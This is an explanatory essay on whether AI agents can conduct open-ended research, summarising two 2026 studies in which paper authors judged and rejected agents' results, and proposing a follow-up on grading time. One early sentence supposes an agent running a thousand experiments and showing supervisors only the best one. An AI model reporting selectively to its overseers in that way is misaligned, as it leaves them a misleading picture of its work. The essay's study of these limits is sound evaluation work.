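AI research includes both tasks that a program can score and tasks that people must judge. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) studied automated research on the first kind. On such a task, an agent can test an idea, see the result and drop the idea without asking anyone. It might run a thousand experiments in a week and show its supervisors only the best one.

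In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) chose questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. No program could score the answers, so the papers' original authors judged them. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended much the same way.

Two papers are too few to estimate how often such work fails. The authors had already studied the question, so they may have preferred their own approach, but they were also unusually well qualified to notice a misleading experiment or a conclusion that the data didn't support. Few other people could have judged the work as well, and a question that no one has studied yet has no original authors to ask.

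Fifty attempts at one question might well have produced a good paper, but the authors would have needed eight hours to read each attempt, or 400 hours in total.

The contrast with scoreable research doesn't prove that a shortage of grading caused the failures. Open-ended research also requires choosing what to measure and recognising which results matter, and the agents might do this badly however much feedback they received. A follow-up could test this by having the original authors comment on drafts for a fixed number of hours, then asking other experts to compare the final papers with ones written without comments. If an hour or two of criticism turned rejected papers into acceptable ones, the agents had needed more of the authors' time.
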